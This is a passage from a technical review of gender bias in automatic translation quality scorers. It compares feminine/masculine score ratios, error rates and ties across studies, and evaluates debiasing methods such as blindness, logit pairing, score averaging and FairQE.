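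They also added artificial gaps to the triage rankings to check whether their method could detect them. It estimated a gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval for the smaller gap included zero, so the method couldn't reliably detect gaps that small. A tester could check a QE test the same way by lowering all feminine scores by 1% and seeing whether the analysis detects the change.

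Equivalence tests are also useful for checking the pairs. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), annotators compared the quality of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal. All the average ratings were within 0.06 of 3, and t-tests found no significant difference. The researchers then ran an equivalence test with a margin of 0.30, which every average passed. Human ratings of gender pairs could support premise 2 in the same way, by showing that people judge the two versions equally good to within a stated margin.

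### Separating gender from general instability

A scorer may react to almost any edit, so a tester needs to know how much the score moves when the name changes but the gender stays the same, such as when Gertrude is changed to Emma rather than Kevin.

*Counter-GAP* (Xie, Kocijan and colleagues, 2023) uses this comparison to test programs that work out which person a pronoun refers to. It takes passages from fiction that each mention two men and two women, and includes four versions of each passage. The first is the original. The second keeps the pronoun's gender but swaps the two men's names with each other, and the two women's names with each other. The other two versions exchange the men and the women, and change words such as "he" and "gentleman" to match. The dataset contains 1,002 of these groups of four.

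For each program, they calculated how often an answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, between versions with different genders. They then subtracted how often this happened between versions with the same gender:

ΔI = inconsistency across genders − inconsistency within genders

A program based on the language model BERT-base gave inconsistent answers for 20.76% of the comparisons across genders and 15.97% of those within genders. Changing names within a gender fails to explain only the difference of 4.79 percentage points.

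The method also detects gender differences that cancel out in the ratio. Suppose a program gets both masculine versions right and both feminine versions wrong in one group, then does the opposite in the next. Its accuracy is 50% for each gender, but its answers are inconsistent in every comparison across genders and in none within them, so ΔI is 100 percentage points. BERT-large showed a milder form of this. Its accuracy was 72.60% on masculine versions and 72.11% on feminine ones, a ratio of 0.993. That difference was not significant, but its ΔI of 2.30 points was.

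The choice of measure affected whether an attempt to reduce bias seemed to work. Xie and colleagues retrained BERT-large with extra examples that had gendered words swapped and names replaced with placeholders. ΔI fell from 2.30 to 1.75 points, but the accuracy gap grew from 0.50 to 2.99 points in favour of the masculine.

Part of ΔI may come from the amount of text that changes, because swaps across genders alter pronouns and other words as well as names. For translations, a closer control would compare two masculine versions of equal quality that differ in about as many words as the masculine and feminine versions do. If their scores differ by 0.02 on average and the scores of gender pairs differ by 0.03, the scorer's general sensitivity to wording could account for most of the 0.03 difference.

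Subtracting average absolute differences can still miss a consistent bias. Suppose rewording a masculine translation raises its score by 0.02 half the time and lowers it by 0.02 the other half, while changing it to the feminine always lowers the score by 0.02. The average absolute difference is 0.02 in both cases, so subtracting one from the other gives 0. The signed averages are 0 for the rewordings and −0.02 for the gender swaps, which shows the preference for the masculine version.

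## Ratios measured in translation quality scorers

In swap tests of more than twenty QE scorers, most gave higher average scores to masculine translations than to equally good feminine ones. The gap is typically a few per cent or less, but it varies with the scorer, the language and the occupation in the text.

### Ratios for gender-ambiguous sources

Zaranis and colleagues tested eleven scorers: three versions of CometKiwi, two of xCOMET, two of MetricX 23 and four prompted language models (Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o). The scorers rated MT-GenEval translations in eight languages. Professional translators wrote these translations, so mistakes in the feminine versions are unlikely to explain a systematic gap in scores.

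The average F/M ratio was below 1 for most scorers and languages, and only the two MetricX scorers in German showed no significant difference. MetricX was also generally the closest to parity in the other languages. Mistral 7B averaged a ratio of 0.996, also close to parity, but it often gives two translations the same score even when one is wrong. The GATE sentences showed the same pattern.

Jang and colleagues measured several newer scorers in 2026, as a baseline for their own method of reducing bias. They used GATE for Spanish, French and Italian, and MT-GenEval for Arabic, German and Hindi. Their average F/M ratios were:

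| Scorer | Spanish | French | Italian | Arabic | German | Hindi | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.983 | 0.978 | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.985 |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.940 | 0.903 | 0.926 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.984 | 0.955 |
| MetricX 24 L | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.978 | 0.962 | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.980 |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.980 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.987 |
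| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.975 | 0.974 | 0.971 |
| o3 | 0.974 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.976 | 0.974 |

All 36 ratios are below 1. The lowest is for CometKiwi 23 XL in French, where feminine versions scored almost 10% lower on average. CometKiwi 22 scored them about 2% lower.

The last two rows show language models that judge translations by listing each error and its severity. Their average ratios are further from 1 than CometKiwi 22's, so using a general-purpose model instead of a specialised scorer did not remove the preference for masculine forms. The more capable model, o3, did only slightly better than GPT-4.1-mini. OpenAI released both in April 2025, and newer judges may behave differently.

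The table can't show whether the preference is stronger in French than in German, because the French and German sentences come from different datasets. GATE includes plural nouns for groups, such as "all those adventurers". CometKiwi 22 gave the Spanish translation 0.7605 with the masculine *aventureros* and 0.7467 with the feminine *aventureras*, a ratio of 0.982. The generic masculine could explain that gap more easily than the gaps on MT-GenEval, whose sentences each concern one person.

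### Do larger scorers have a stronger preference?

Zaranis and colleagues report that larger models had a stronger preference for the masculine. The preference was weakest in CometKiwi 22, stronger in CometKiwi 23 XL and strongest in CometKiwi 23 XXL. Among the prompted language models, it grew from Mistral 7B to Gemma 2 9B to Llama 3.1 70B (7B means about 7 billion parameters).

Neither comparison isolates the effect of model size. CometKiwi 22 and 23 come from different years, and the three language models come from different companies, so they differ in training as well. MetricX 24 allows a closer comparison because L and XL are two sizes from the same release. XL was nearer to parity on average, mostly because of Arabic, where its ratio was 0.994 and L's was 0.962.

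Differences in scale may also explain part of the trend in CometKiwi. If one scorer spreads its scores more widely than another, the same preference will produce a ratio further from 1. Jang and colleagues report standard deviations that allow a rough check. In French, the average ratio for CometKiwi 22 is 0.022 below 1, and the ratios of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.035. For CometKiwi 23 XL, the gap is 0.097 and the standard deviation is 0.148. Both gaps are between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. By this measure, CometKiwi 23 XL has a clearly stronger preference than CometKiwi 22 only in Italian, and a slightly weaker one in Arabic, German and Hindi.

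A larger scorer might also be better at detecting gender. When the source sentence stated the person's gender, the three CometKiwi scorers had average error rates of 11%, 9% and 7%, from smallest to largest. Being more sensitive to gender markers would help a scorer score the wrong form lower, but it would also make any preference more visible when both forms are correct.

### Neutral wording

Zaranis and colleagues compared neutral and gendered translations in Italian, Spanish and German. Every scorer except MetricX and Mistral 7B gave the neutral versions significantly lower scores, and the gap was largest in Spanish. The gap grew with model size within the CometKiwi family.

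The newer MetricX scorers also gave gendered wording higher scores than neutral wording. Jang and colleagues divided the neutral score by the gendered score for five scorers in the same three languages, and all fifteen averages were below 1. They ranged from 0.944 for CometKiwi 23 XL in Italian to 0.992 for MetricX 24 L in German.

These results are weaker evidence of bias than the F/M ratios, because some of the gap could come from neutral rewordings that changed the meaning, as in the Spanish sentence about pensioners.

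### Differences between occupations

The sentences in MT-GenEval and GATE can't show much about individual occupations, but GAMBIT+ covers every occupation in the International Labour Organization's standard classification. Filandrianos and colleagues built it for the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, whose organisers collected scores from competitors and ran several baseline scorers themselves. The texts are short stories, news reports, statements, conversations and presentations. Three source languages (English, Turkish and Finnish) and eleven target languages make 33 language pairs, each with 8,771 items.

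The ten scorers use very different scales, so Filandrianos and colleagues report a normalised difference, which is the absolute difference between the two scores as a percentage of the scorer's range. Because this doesn't show which gender scored higher, they added a sign in the analysis of occupations, plus when the average masculine score was higher and minus when the average feminine score was higher.

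For CometKiwi 22, the average absolute difference was 0.01 on scores between about 0.62 and 0.87, or 1.2% to 1.6% of the score. That is close to the 1.5% gap in the ratios from Jang and colleagues, although their figure accounts for the direction of each gap.

The ten occupations with the strongest preference for the masculine included ships' engineers, plumbers and shotfirers, who set off explosives. Averaged over all scorers, their masculine versions scored higher by 15.4% to 18.0% of the range. Fashion models, child-care workers and midwives were among the ten with the strongest preference for the feminine, where the gaps were only 0.8% to 7.2%.

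The averages hide differences between scorers in the second group, the ten occupations that people stereotypically associate with women. Only MetricX-25, its variant MetricX-25-QE and UvA-MT gave the feminine versions higher average scores in all ten. Five of the other scorers gave the masculine versions higher average scores in at least eight.

MetricX-25-QE's scores matched the stereotypes more closely. They were higher for the masculine by 21% to 36% of the metric's range in the first group, and higher for the feminine by 11% to 28% in the second. Such differences can cancel out on MT-GenEval, which balances stereotypically male and female jobs. This may be one reason the older MetricX 23 appeared close to parity there.

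### A problem with the reported ranges

Some of the percentages in GAMBIT+ are unreliable because the ranges behind them are too narrow. The table shows five of the ten scorers:

| Scorer | Average absolute difference | Reported lowest and highest scores | Range | Normalised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UvA-MT | 0.1314 | −0.521 and −0.395 | 0.126 | 104.3% |
| rankedCOMET | 0.0455 | 0.468 and 0.532 | 0.064 | 71.1% |
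| MetricX-25-QE | 0.5711 | −8.253 and −3.467 | 4.787 | 11.9% |
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.0100 | 0.623 and 0.865 | 0.242 | 4.1% |
| Polyic-3 | 0.6197 | 74.547 and 94.533 | 19.985 | 3.1% |

Filandrianos and colleagues report an average difference for UvA-MT that is larger than its range, so that range can't include all the individual scores. The figure for rankedCOMET is possible but implausible, because for the average difference to be 71% of the range, most texts would need one version scored near the top of the range and the other near the bottom.

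The limits may instead be the lowest and highest of a set of averages, such as one average for each occupation or language. Averages vary less than individual scores, which would make the range too small and the percentages too large. The paper doesn't describe such a step, so this is only a guess. Recalculating the range from the individual scores would show whether it is correct.

The error doesn't affect the absolute differences, the significance tests or the direction of the gaps. But averaging the percentages across scorers gives too much weight to those with the narrowest ranges.

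It may also have created an apparent effect of the source language. In seven of the eleven target languages, the average normalised difference was roughly 7 to 10 percentage points higher with English sources than with Finnish or Turkish ones. Filandrianos and colleagues suggest that English may strengthen associations between gender and occupation because it marks gender more than Finnish or Turkish does, but they note that this doesn't explain why four languages showed no such increase.

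A simpler explanation is that UvA-MT scored only translations from English. The other nine scorers have an average normalised difference of about 13%. Adding a tenth scorer at 104% raises the average by 9 points, to about 22%. In Greek, Spanish, French and Portuguese, the source language changed the average by less than one point. Both results would follow if UvA-MT scored only the other seven languages, although the paper says it scored all eleven.

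### Invented feminine forms

A language model wrote the translations in GAMBIT+, and some of the feminine forms it used don't exist. Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined the Icelandic pairs in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, a review of Icelandic test sets. They explain that Icelandic generally uses masculine nouns for occupations, whatever the person's gender. In an earlier study of 394 occupational terms, 381 were masculine and only eight were feminine.

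The model often made up a feminine counterpart. For "writer", it produced *rithöfundarkonunnar*, which isn't an Icelandic word. For "nuclear power plant operator", it invented a term, used it in both versions and added "(fem.)" to one. A good scorer should mark down such translations, so a lower score for the feminine version would not be evidence of bias. Ingimundarson and colleagues wonder how much these forms affected the Icelandic results. They did not count the faulty pairs or recalculate the scores without them.

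Icelandic had some of the largest score differences in GAMBIT+, but it accounts for only three of the 33 language pairs. The same problem could matter more when comparing occupations. In any language, a model is more likely to invent a feminine form for a job such as shotfirer, which may not have an established one, than for nurse. Some of the apparent stereotyping could therefore come from faulty feminine translations of male-dominated jobs. To find out, native speakers would need to check the pairs for those jobs.

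This objection doesn't apply to the ratios from MT-GenEval and GATE, whose feminine forms come from professional translators and linguists. These ratios are the better evidence that scorers generally prefer masculine forms, while GAMBIT+ adds evidence that the preference varies by occupation.

### Possible causes

None of these studies retrained a scorer to find out why it prefers masculine forms. The evidence for each explanation is indirect.

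Zaranis and colleagues suggest that MetricX 23 came closest to parity because its training data, unlike that of the Comet scorers, included artificial examples that gave reference translations a perfect score. Both members of an MT-GenEval pair are reference translations, so a scorer trained to recognise them might rate both highly, with little effect from one changed word. Zaranis and colleagues did not test this hypothesis. If MetricX 24 was trained on similar examples, its French ratios of about 0.97 are evidence against it. A direct test would be to train a scorer with and without the artificial examples and compare the ratios.

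If masculine forms are more common in a language model's training text, the model may assign them a higher probability and score them higher. *ConGA* found a similar tendency in two translation systems, TowerLLM and mBART, which produced too many masculine forms and too few feminine ones in Italian, especially when the English was neutral or ambiguous.

UvA-MT has the most direct link to scoring. Wu and Monz (2025), in *UvA-MT at WMT25 Evaluation Task*, score a translation by the probability that a language model assigns to it, adjusted to bring the result closer to measures of quality. A rare feminine word would lower that probability even if the translation were correct.

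Score gaps in GAMBIT+ tend to grow with the share of words that differ, which gives this explanation some support. With English sources, Filandrianos and colleagues report a correlation of 0.47 for UvA-MT and between 0.02 and 0.20 for the other scorers. If every rare word reduced the score a little further, we would expect a strong correlation. But the calculation used absolute gaps, so it shows only that more gendered words go with larger differences, not that the feminine version loses more with each additional one.

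The effect of occupational stereotypes on scores is hard to separate from the effect of word rarity. Feminine words for midwives are common in text partly because most midwives are women, so both explanations predict a higher score for the feminine form. Researchers could compare feminine forms that are equally common but name jobs with different shares of women.

Word counts alone may also be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied OLMo 3, a language model whose developers published its training data and a copy from each stage of training. They asked each copy for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. The odds that the character was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage of fine-tuning as before it, and 3.14 times as high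 after the last.

Yet feminine words were only 7.7% more common than masculine ones in the first-stage data, and most of the 15 occupations appeared there mainly in connection with men. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus of feminine words was too small to explain the change. Writing English stories is a different task from scoring translations, but the same approach could work for a QE scorer. Its developers could save copies during training and run the swap test on each to see when the preference appears.

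**Human ratings.** CometKiwi and similar scorers learn to predict people's ratings of translations. If the raters marked down feminine forms, the scorers would learn to do the same. Even with fair ratings, scorers could learn to treat feminine words as a sign of poor quality if the translations about women in the training data really were worse. Murillo and colleagues found that some systems produced slightly better Basque translations when the person in the source was a man, and a scorer's training data could contain a similar difference.

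Imitating human raters is unlikely to be the whole explanation. GPT-4.1-mini and o3 are general-purpose models that weren't built to predict translation ratings, and their ratios are also below 1. UvA-MT also favoured the masculine, although its score starts from a model's own probabilities. Wu and Monz contrast this approach with scorers such as CometKiwi that learned from human annotations.

The preference doesn't depend on how a scorer processes the source either. The baseline sentinel-cand takes only the translation as input, yet it scored the masculine translation higher by 6% to 16% of its range in the ten occupations with the largest masculine gaps. Misreading the English as referring to a man can't explain this preference.

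Researchers could test the role of human ratings by showing each rater only one version from each MT-GenEval pair and comparing the average scores for masculine and feminine versions. If the averages were equal, a general dislike of feminine forms among raters could not explain why the automated scorers rate masculine forms higher.

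## Ways a scorer can reach a ratio of 1

A scorer may give both members of a gender pair the same score because they are equally good. It may also do so because it does not use the gendered word, because its scores are too coarse to show a difference, or because a developer forced the scores to match. The F/M ratio is 1 in all four cases. Gender-explicit sources help distinguish these cases, because a good scorer should give the correct translation of such a source a higher score.

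### Scorers that ignore the translation

Filandrianos and colleagues left one scorer, sentinel-src, out of their analysis. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues built it in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) to check how an annual translation conference ranks scorers. They trained a language model to predict human ratings of translations from the source sentences alone. It therefore gives both translations in a pair the same score, and its F/M ratio is exactly 1 for every pair.

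Sentinel-src still predicts human ratings surprisingly well because some sentences are harder to translate than others. On Chinese-to-English data from 2023, it tied for fourth when the ranking pooled translations of different sentences, ahead of established scorers that do read the translation. When Perrella and colleagues compared only translations of the same sentence, it fell to last place, tied with a random baseline. On some measures in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025), a later study of such rankings, it gets exactly 0.

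A scorer can therefore agree with human ratings without using the words that differ within a gender pair. Perrella and colleagues suspect that some leading scorers rely partly on the same patterns, which would move their ratios towards 1. Suppose a scorer's assessment of two translations gives 0.80 for the feminine and 0.84 for the masculine, and its estimate from the source alone is 0.82. If it averages each assessment with that estimate, the scores become 0.81 and 0.83. The ratio rises from 0.952 to 0.976, although the scorer's assessment of the translations has not changed.

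### Coarse scores and ties

Mistral 7B, a prompted language model, had an average F/M ratio of 0.996 on ambiguous sources. But when the source sentence stated the person's gender, Zaranis and colleagues found that the model failed to give the correct translation the higher score 74% of the time. The prompted models mostly gave scores of 85, 90, 95 or 100, so two translations often got the same score even when one was wrong.

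Zaranis and colleagues count such ties as errors because the scorer has failed to pick the correct form. The table shows the large effect of this choice on sources where the preceding sentence reveals the gender. The figures for the two language models come from their reported error and tie rates, and those for sentinel-src follow from its design.

| Scorer | Ties | Wrong form scores higher | Error rate, ties as errors | Error rate, ties as half an error | Error rate, ties left out |
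|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sentinel-src | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | Undefined |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 3% | 88% | 45% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 6% | 44% | 25% | 9% |

Leaving ties out would make Mistral 7B look fairly accurate, even though it chose between the two forms in only 15% of cases. Counting a tie as half an error gives the expected result if a developer breaks ties at random. The strict rule exposes scorers that can't tell the forms apart, but it counts a tie as the same mistake as favouring the wrong form, so a tester should also report the tie rate.

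Ties also affect the error-rate ratio. Mistral 7B's error rates were 96% on feminine sources and 79% on masculine ones, a ratio of 1.22, and Zaranis and colleagues describe it as balanced between genders. But an error rate can't exceed 100%, so with 79% errors on masculine sources, the ratio couldn't have been higher than 1.27. The difference looks larger in the success rates, since Mistral 7B scored the correct form higher for 21% of masculine sources and only 4% of feminine ones.

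GPT-4o's error rates were 61% on feminine sources and 24% on masculine ones. It gave the wrong form a strictly higher score in only about 6% of all cases, so most of the 37-point gap must come from extra ties on feminine sources. A masculine preference could produce this pattern. For example, a scorer might deduct 5 points for the wrong gender and another 5 for any feminine form. On a masculine source, the correct translation would then score 10 points higher than the wrong one. On a feminine source, both translations would lose 5 points and tie.

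### Equal scores for two correct translations

The own-source ratio, which compares two correct translations, can be almost exactly 1 while the scorer makes many mistakes, as the results of Zaranis and colleagues show for sources that state the gender within the sentence:

| Scorer | Own-source ratio | Error rate | Error-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.997 | 11% | 1.70 |
| CometKiwi 23 XXL | 1.003 | 7% | 0.87 |
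| xCOMET XL | 0.988 | 10% | 1.81 |
| MetricX 23 XL | 1.000 | 12% | 1.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 28% | 1.36 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.000 | 74% | 1.13 |

Three scorers have an own-source ratio of 1.000, but their error rates range from 12% to 74%.

CometKiwi 22's error-rate ratio of 1.70 is an average over eight languages, and the ratios for individual languages differ widely. In Hindi the ratio was 0.68, meaning more errors on masculine sources. Jang and colleagues, who used sentences from the same dataset, found that CometKiwi 22 picked the correct form 55.3% of the time in Hindi, against 95.0% in Arabic and 99.2% in German. Its errors therefore seem to be concentrated in Hindi, where the disparity is reversed, while German, with a ratio of 2.5, has very few errors.

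CometKiwi 23 XXL appears to be the exception in the table, with slightly fewer errors on feminine sources. That result did not hold for machine translations. Zaranis and colleagues ran the sources through Google Translate and kept the pairs in which both translations had the right gender and similar quality, about half of them. On these pairs, CometKiwi 23 XXL had an error-rate ratio of 1.62, and all seven specialised scorers had ratios above 1, from 1.17 to 1.96.

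### Training a scorer to disregard identity words

Developers can also change a scorer so that it treats both versions alike. Garg and colleagues tried three ways of doing this with toxicity scorers trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments. They chose 47 single words for identity groups, used 35 in training and held back 12 to see whether the effect carried over to new words.

**Blindness** replaces every identity word on a list with the same marker before the scorer processes the comment. The marker indicates that the comment mentions a group but not which one.

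**Augmentation** adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped. Each copy keeps the original's label, so if a comment about one group is labelled harmless, the training data also contains the same comment about another group, labelled harmless.

**Logit pairing** adds a penalty during training whenever the scorer treats a comment and its altered version differently. Training minimises

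Σ J(f(x), y) + λ × Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

where J is the usual penalty for predicting f(x) when the true label is y, and x′ is a randomly chosen altered version of comment x. The logit g(x) is the score before its conversion to a probability, so a probability p has the logit ln(p/(1 − p)). The number λ sets how much equal treatment counts relative to accuracy. For "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02, the logits are 3.89 and −3.89, and the added penalty is 7.78λ.

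The table shows the average gap between the scores of a comment and its altered versions, along with the scores for those two sentences:

| Method | Gap, non-toxic comments | Gap, toxic comments | Gap, non-toxic comments with held-back words | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.140 | 0.241 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
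| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.155 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness and logit pairing both give the two sentences a ratio of 1, but only the scorer trained with logit pairing passes these harmless sentences. Garg and colleagues classify a comment as toxic if it scores above 0.5, so the blind scorer flags both, including one that the original scorer had passed. For some groups, most of the training comments that mention them may be insults, and the blind scorer applies whatever it learned from the shared marker to every group on the list.

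Neither method helps much with words outside the training list. "Christian" was held out of that list, and the blind scorer gave "Some people are Christian" 0.16 but "Some people are Jewish" 0.61. The original scores were 0.04 and 0.28, so blinding widened the gap from 0.24 to 0.45.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, with scorers from every method having a 0.962 to 0.964 chance of ranking a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. But that test used Wikipedia comments, which mention identity groups less often than the forum comments in the fairness tests. Among forum comments that mentioned a group, the scorers with smaller gaps recognised more harmless comments but missed more toxic ones.

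Some of these missed comments had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning that only one version is an insult. Garg and colleagues examined the toxic comments on which the original scorer and the λ = 5 scorer disagreed. The λ = 5 scorer missed 83 that the original caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterfactual. It caught 20 that the original missed, none of which had one. Asymmetry therefore explains about a third of the new misses. The other 56 suggest that the scorer also lost useful information in other ways.

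Garg and colleagues tried to protect asymmetric comments by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments. With λ = 1, the gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the scorer had learned to represent the identity words almost identically and used the same representations for every comment.

Treating pairs equally also widened one gap between identity groups. The average gap in the share of toxic comments caught rose from 8.2 percentage points to 11.4 with blindness and 11.2 with logit pairing. The gap in the share of harmless comments passed fell from 8.4 points to about 4 with either method.

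A developer could make a QE scorer blind to gender by replacing *bibliotecario* and *bibliotecaria*, and the words that agree with them, with shared markers. Its F/M ratio would then be 1. But the scorer could no longer penalize *la bibliotecaria* as a translation of "the librarian" in "the librarian lost his keys."

### Averaging the scores of both versions

A developer can also leave the scorer alone and average its outputs. The system scores both versions and gives each of them

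(score of the feminine version + score of the masculine version) ÷ 2

Averaging a scorer's results for the original and gender-swapped versions of an input, and giving both versions that average, makes the ratio exactly 1. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.84 both become 0.82. Swapping the versions only changes the order of the sum, so this works for any pair and any scorer, however biased.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, proved a more general result for predictions about people. Their method predicts an outcome for a person and for that person's counterfactual, then averages the two, weighting each by the share of the population with that value of the protected attribute. If 30% of applicants are women, and a scorer gives Anna 60 points and her male counterpart 70, both get 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 70 = 67.

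Averaging the scores for the two versions of a record makes any scorer counterfactually fair, provided the counterfactuals are correct. Zhou and colleagues also show that, if the original scorer is as accurate as possible, no other counterfactually fair scorer is more accurate than the average. Their proof assumes that the background variables are independent of the protected attribute and that a person's record and attribute determine those variables exactly. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a related method that averages a model's internal representations of the two versions before the model makes a prediction.

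The best fair scorer can still be much less accurate than the original. For one person, suppose the expected outcomes in the two worlds differ by d, and a share p of the population has one value of the attribute. A single prediction for both worlds adds at least

p × (1 − p) × d²

to the average squared error. In Anna's case this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 10² = 21 if the scores of 60 and 70 were the true expected outcomes. If gender has no effect on the outcome, d is 0 and averaging costs nothing.

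When the source is ambiguous, either gender form is correct, so d is 0 and averaging the two forms' scores removes a preference that the scorer shouldn't have. When the source is explicit, averaging also removes the preference for the correct form. For "The librarian lost his keys", the scorer from the earlier example gives the correct masculine translation 0.80 and the incorrect feminine one 0.68. After averaging, both get 0.74. Every explicit source now produces a tie, so the error rate is 100% for both genders if ties count as errors. The F/M ratio and the error-rate ratio are then both exactly 1, although the scorer can't detect any gender mistakes.

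The guarantee also depends on how the system makes the other version. If a program edits the feminine version into the masculine one but doesn't recover the original when it edits back, the two averages will involve different texts and may not match. Zhou and colleagues give a limit on the gap such errors can leave. If the estimated counterfactuals are off by at most ε, and the scorer's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in its input, the average gap is at most L × ε.

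A scorer that averages a résumé's scores under the names Anna and Adam removes only the effect of the name, and it still deducts points for Anna's career gap.

### Correcting scores only when gender shouldn't matter

Jang and colleagues designed FairQE to treat ambiguous and explicit sources differently. It combines an ordinary QE scorer with a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, in four steps:

1. **Finding gender cues.** The language model reads the source and the translation. It lists expressions that state a gender, such as "he", and expressions that leave it open, such as "doctor". If it finds none, the QE score stays unchanged.
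2. **Writing variants.** The language model swaps the gendered words to make feminine, masculine and neutral versions of the translation. If the source is explicit, it also checks whether the translation has the right gender.
3. **Scoring twice.** The QE scorer rates the translation and its variants. The language model separately rates the translation, starting from 100 and deducting 15, 5 or 1 points for each error according to its severity. Its instructions are to disregard gender if the source is ambiguous and to count the wrong gender as an error if the source is explicit.
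4. **Combining the scores.** The more biased the QE scores appear, the more weight FairQE gives to the language model.

For an ambiguous source, the measure of bias, b₁, is the difference between the highest and lowest QE scores among the translation and its variants. For an explicit source, the measure, b₂, is the amount by which a version with the wrong gender outscores the correct one, or 0 if it doesn't. FairQE then calculates

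B = 5b₁ + 5b₂

w = B ÷ (1 + B)

final score = w × language model's score + (1 − w) × QE score

with both scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

If an ambiguous source has feminine and masculine translations with QE scores of 0.80 and 0.84, and we ignore the neutral variant, then b₁ is 0.04, B is 0.20 and w is 0.20 ÷ 1.20, or about 0.17. If the language model gives both versions the same score, the gap between the final scores is 0.83 × 0.04, or about 0.033, so the correction removes only a sixth of the gap. It removes a larger share of larger gaps, cutting one of 0.20 to 0.10, but barely affects one of 0.01.

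For an explicit source with only two versions, the formulas reverse the order only if the language model scores the lower-ranked version more than 0.20 above the other, whatever the original gap. Suppose the correct feminine translation has a QE score of 0.80 and the wrong masculine one has 0.85, so b₂ is 0.05 and w is 0.20. If the language model gives the correct version 0.95 and the wrong one 0.80, after deducting 15 points for a critical error, the final scores are 0.83 and 0.84, and the wrong version still ranks higher.

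FairQE improved parity and accuracy. With CometKiwi 22 as the QE scorer, the F/M ratio averaged over six languages rose from 0.985 to 0.994. Accuracy on explicit sources rose from 55.3% to 74.0% in Hindi, from 95.0% to 97.3% in Arabic and from 99.2% to 99.7% in German. Average agreement with human ratings of English-to-German translations rose from 0.743 to 0.812. The language model added about a tenth of a cent to the cost of each translation.

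These gains are evidence that a scorer can move towards a ratio of 1 without losing its ability to detect the wrong gender. But some of the movement came from raising feminine scores too far. In the Spanish example about "all those adventurers", CometKiwi 22 gave the masculine translation 0.7605 and the feminine one 0.7467. The language model gave both 95 out of 100, so a consistent correction would have brought the two scores closer together. However, the language model found a gender cue only when it read the feminine version, perhaps because the masculine plural can refer to a mixed group. FairQE raised the feminine score to 0.8420 and left the masculine score unchanged. This moved the ratio from 0.982 to 1.107, which is about six times as far from 1.

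That example also shows why the corrections can be larger than those the formulas give for two versions. A final score of 0.8420 implies that the language model had a weight of 0.47, which requires the QE scores to span about 0.18. The scores of the feminine and masculine versions differ by only 0.014, so a neutral variant probably received a much lower score.

Uneven corrections may be common. When Jang and colleagues used CometKiwi 23 XL as the QE scorer, FairQE changed the average German ratio from 0.991 to 1.022, which is more than twice as far from 1. If FairQE gave the language model the same weight for both versions of a pair, the final ratio would lie between CometKiwi's ratio and the language model's. Both averaged below 1 in German, since the language model's ratio on its own was 0.988 despite instructions to disregard gender. The average of 1.022 therefore suggests that FairQE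 often raised the feminine score more than the masculine one.

Overcorrected pairs can offset pairs that still favour the masculine, which brings the average ratio closer to 1 without making the scores within each pair more equal. The next table uses the means and standard deviations that Jang and colleagues report for CometKiwi 22. The typical distance is the root mean square distance of the pairs' ratios from 1.

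| Language | Average ratio before | Average ratio with FairQE | Typical distance from 1 before | Typical distance from 1 with FairQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.983 | 0.995 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| French | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.041 | 0.038 |
| Italian | 0.979 | 0.992 | 0.058 | 0.026 |
| Arabic | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.049 | 0.053 |
| German | 0.994 | 0.999 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| Hindi | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

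The average ratio moved closer to 1 in every language. Scores within individual pairs became much more equal in Italian and somewhat more equal in Hindi, but changed little in Spanish and French and became slightly less equal in Arabic and German. The German average of 0.999 includes cases where the language model correctly classified the source as ambiguous, which had a ratio of 1.003, and other cases with lower ratios. The model misclassified the source or found no cue in a third of the German cases.

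### Reporting parity together with accuracy

Zaranis and colleagues call a QE scorer biased if it systematically prefers one gender for ambiguous sources, or if it makes disproportionately more errors for one gender when the source is explicit. Sentinel-src meets neither condition, because it has no preference and fails equally often for both genders. A test for bias therefore needs to include the error rate as well as the ratio.

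In *AI's Fairness Problem*, Wang, Phan and colleagues make a similar argument about language models in general. They want developers to measure separately whether a model treats groups differently when the context calls for it, since the usual fairness measures can favour models that ignore group differences altogether.

The results of Jang and colleagues show how much the F/M ratio leaves out. Here the ratio comes from ambiguous sources, and accuracy is the share of explicit sources for which the correct translation scored strictly higher:

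| Scorer | German ratio | German accuracy | Hindi ratio | Hindi accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 | 0.994 | 99.2% | 0.991 | 55.3% |
| CometKiwi 23 XL | 0.991 | 98.7% | 0.984 | 73.1% |
| MetricX 24 XL | 0.999 | 98.5% | 0.999 | 78.9% |
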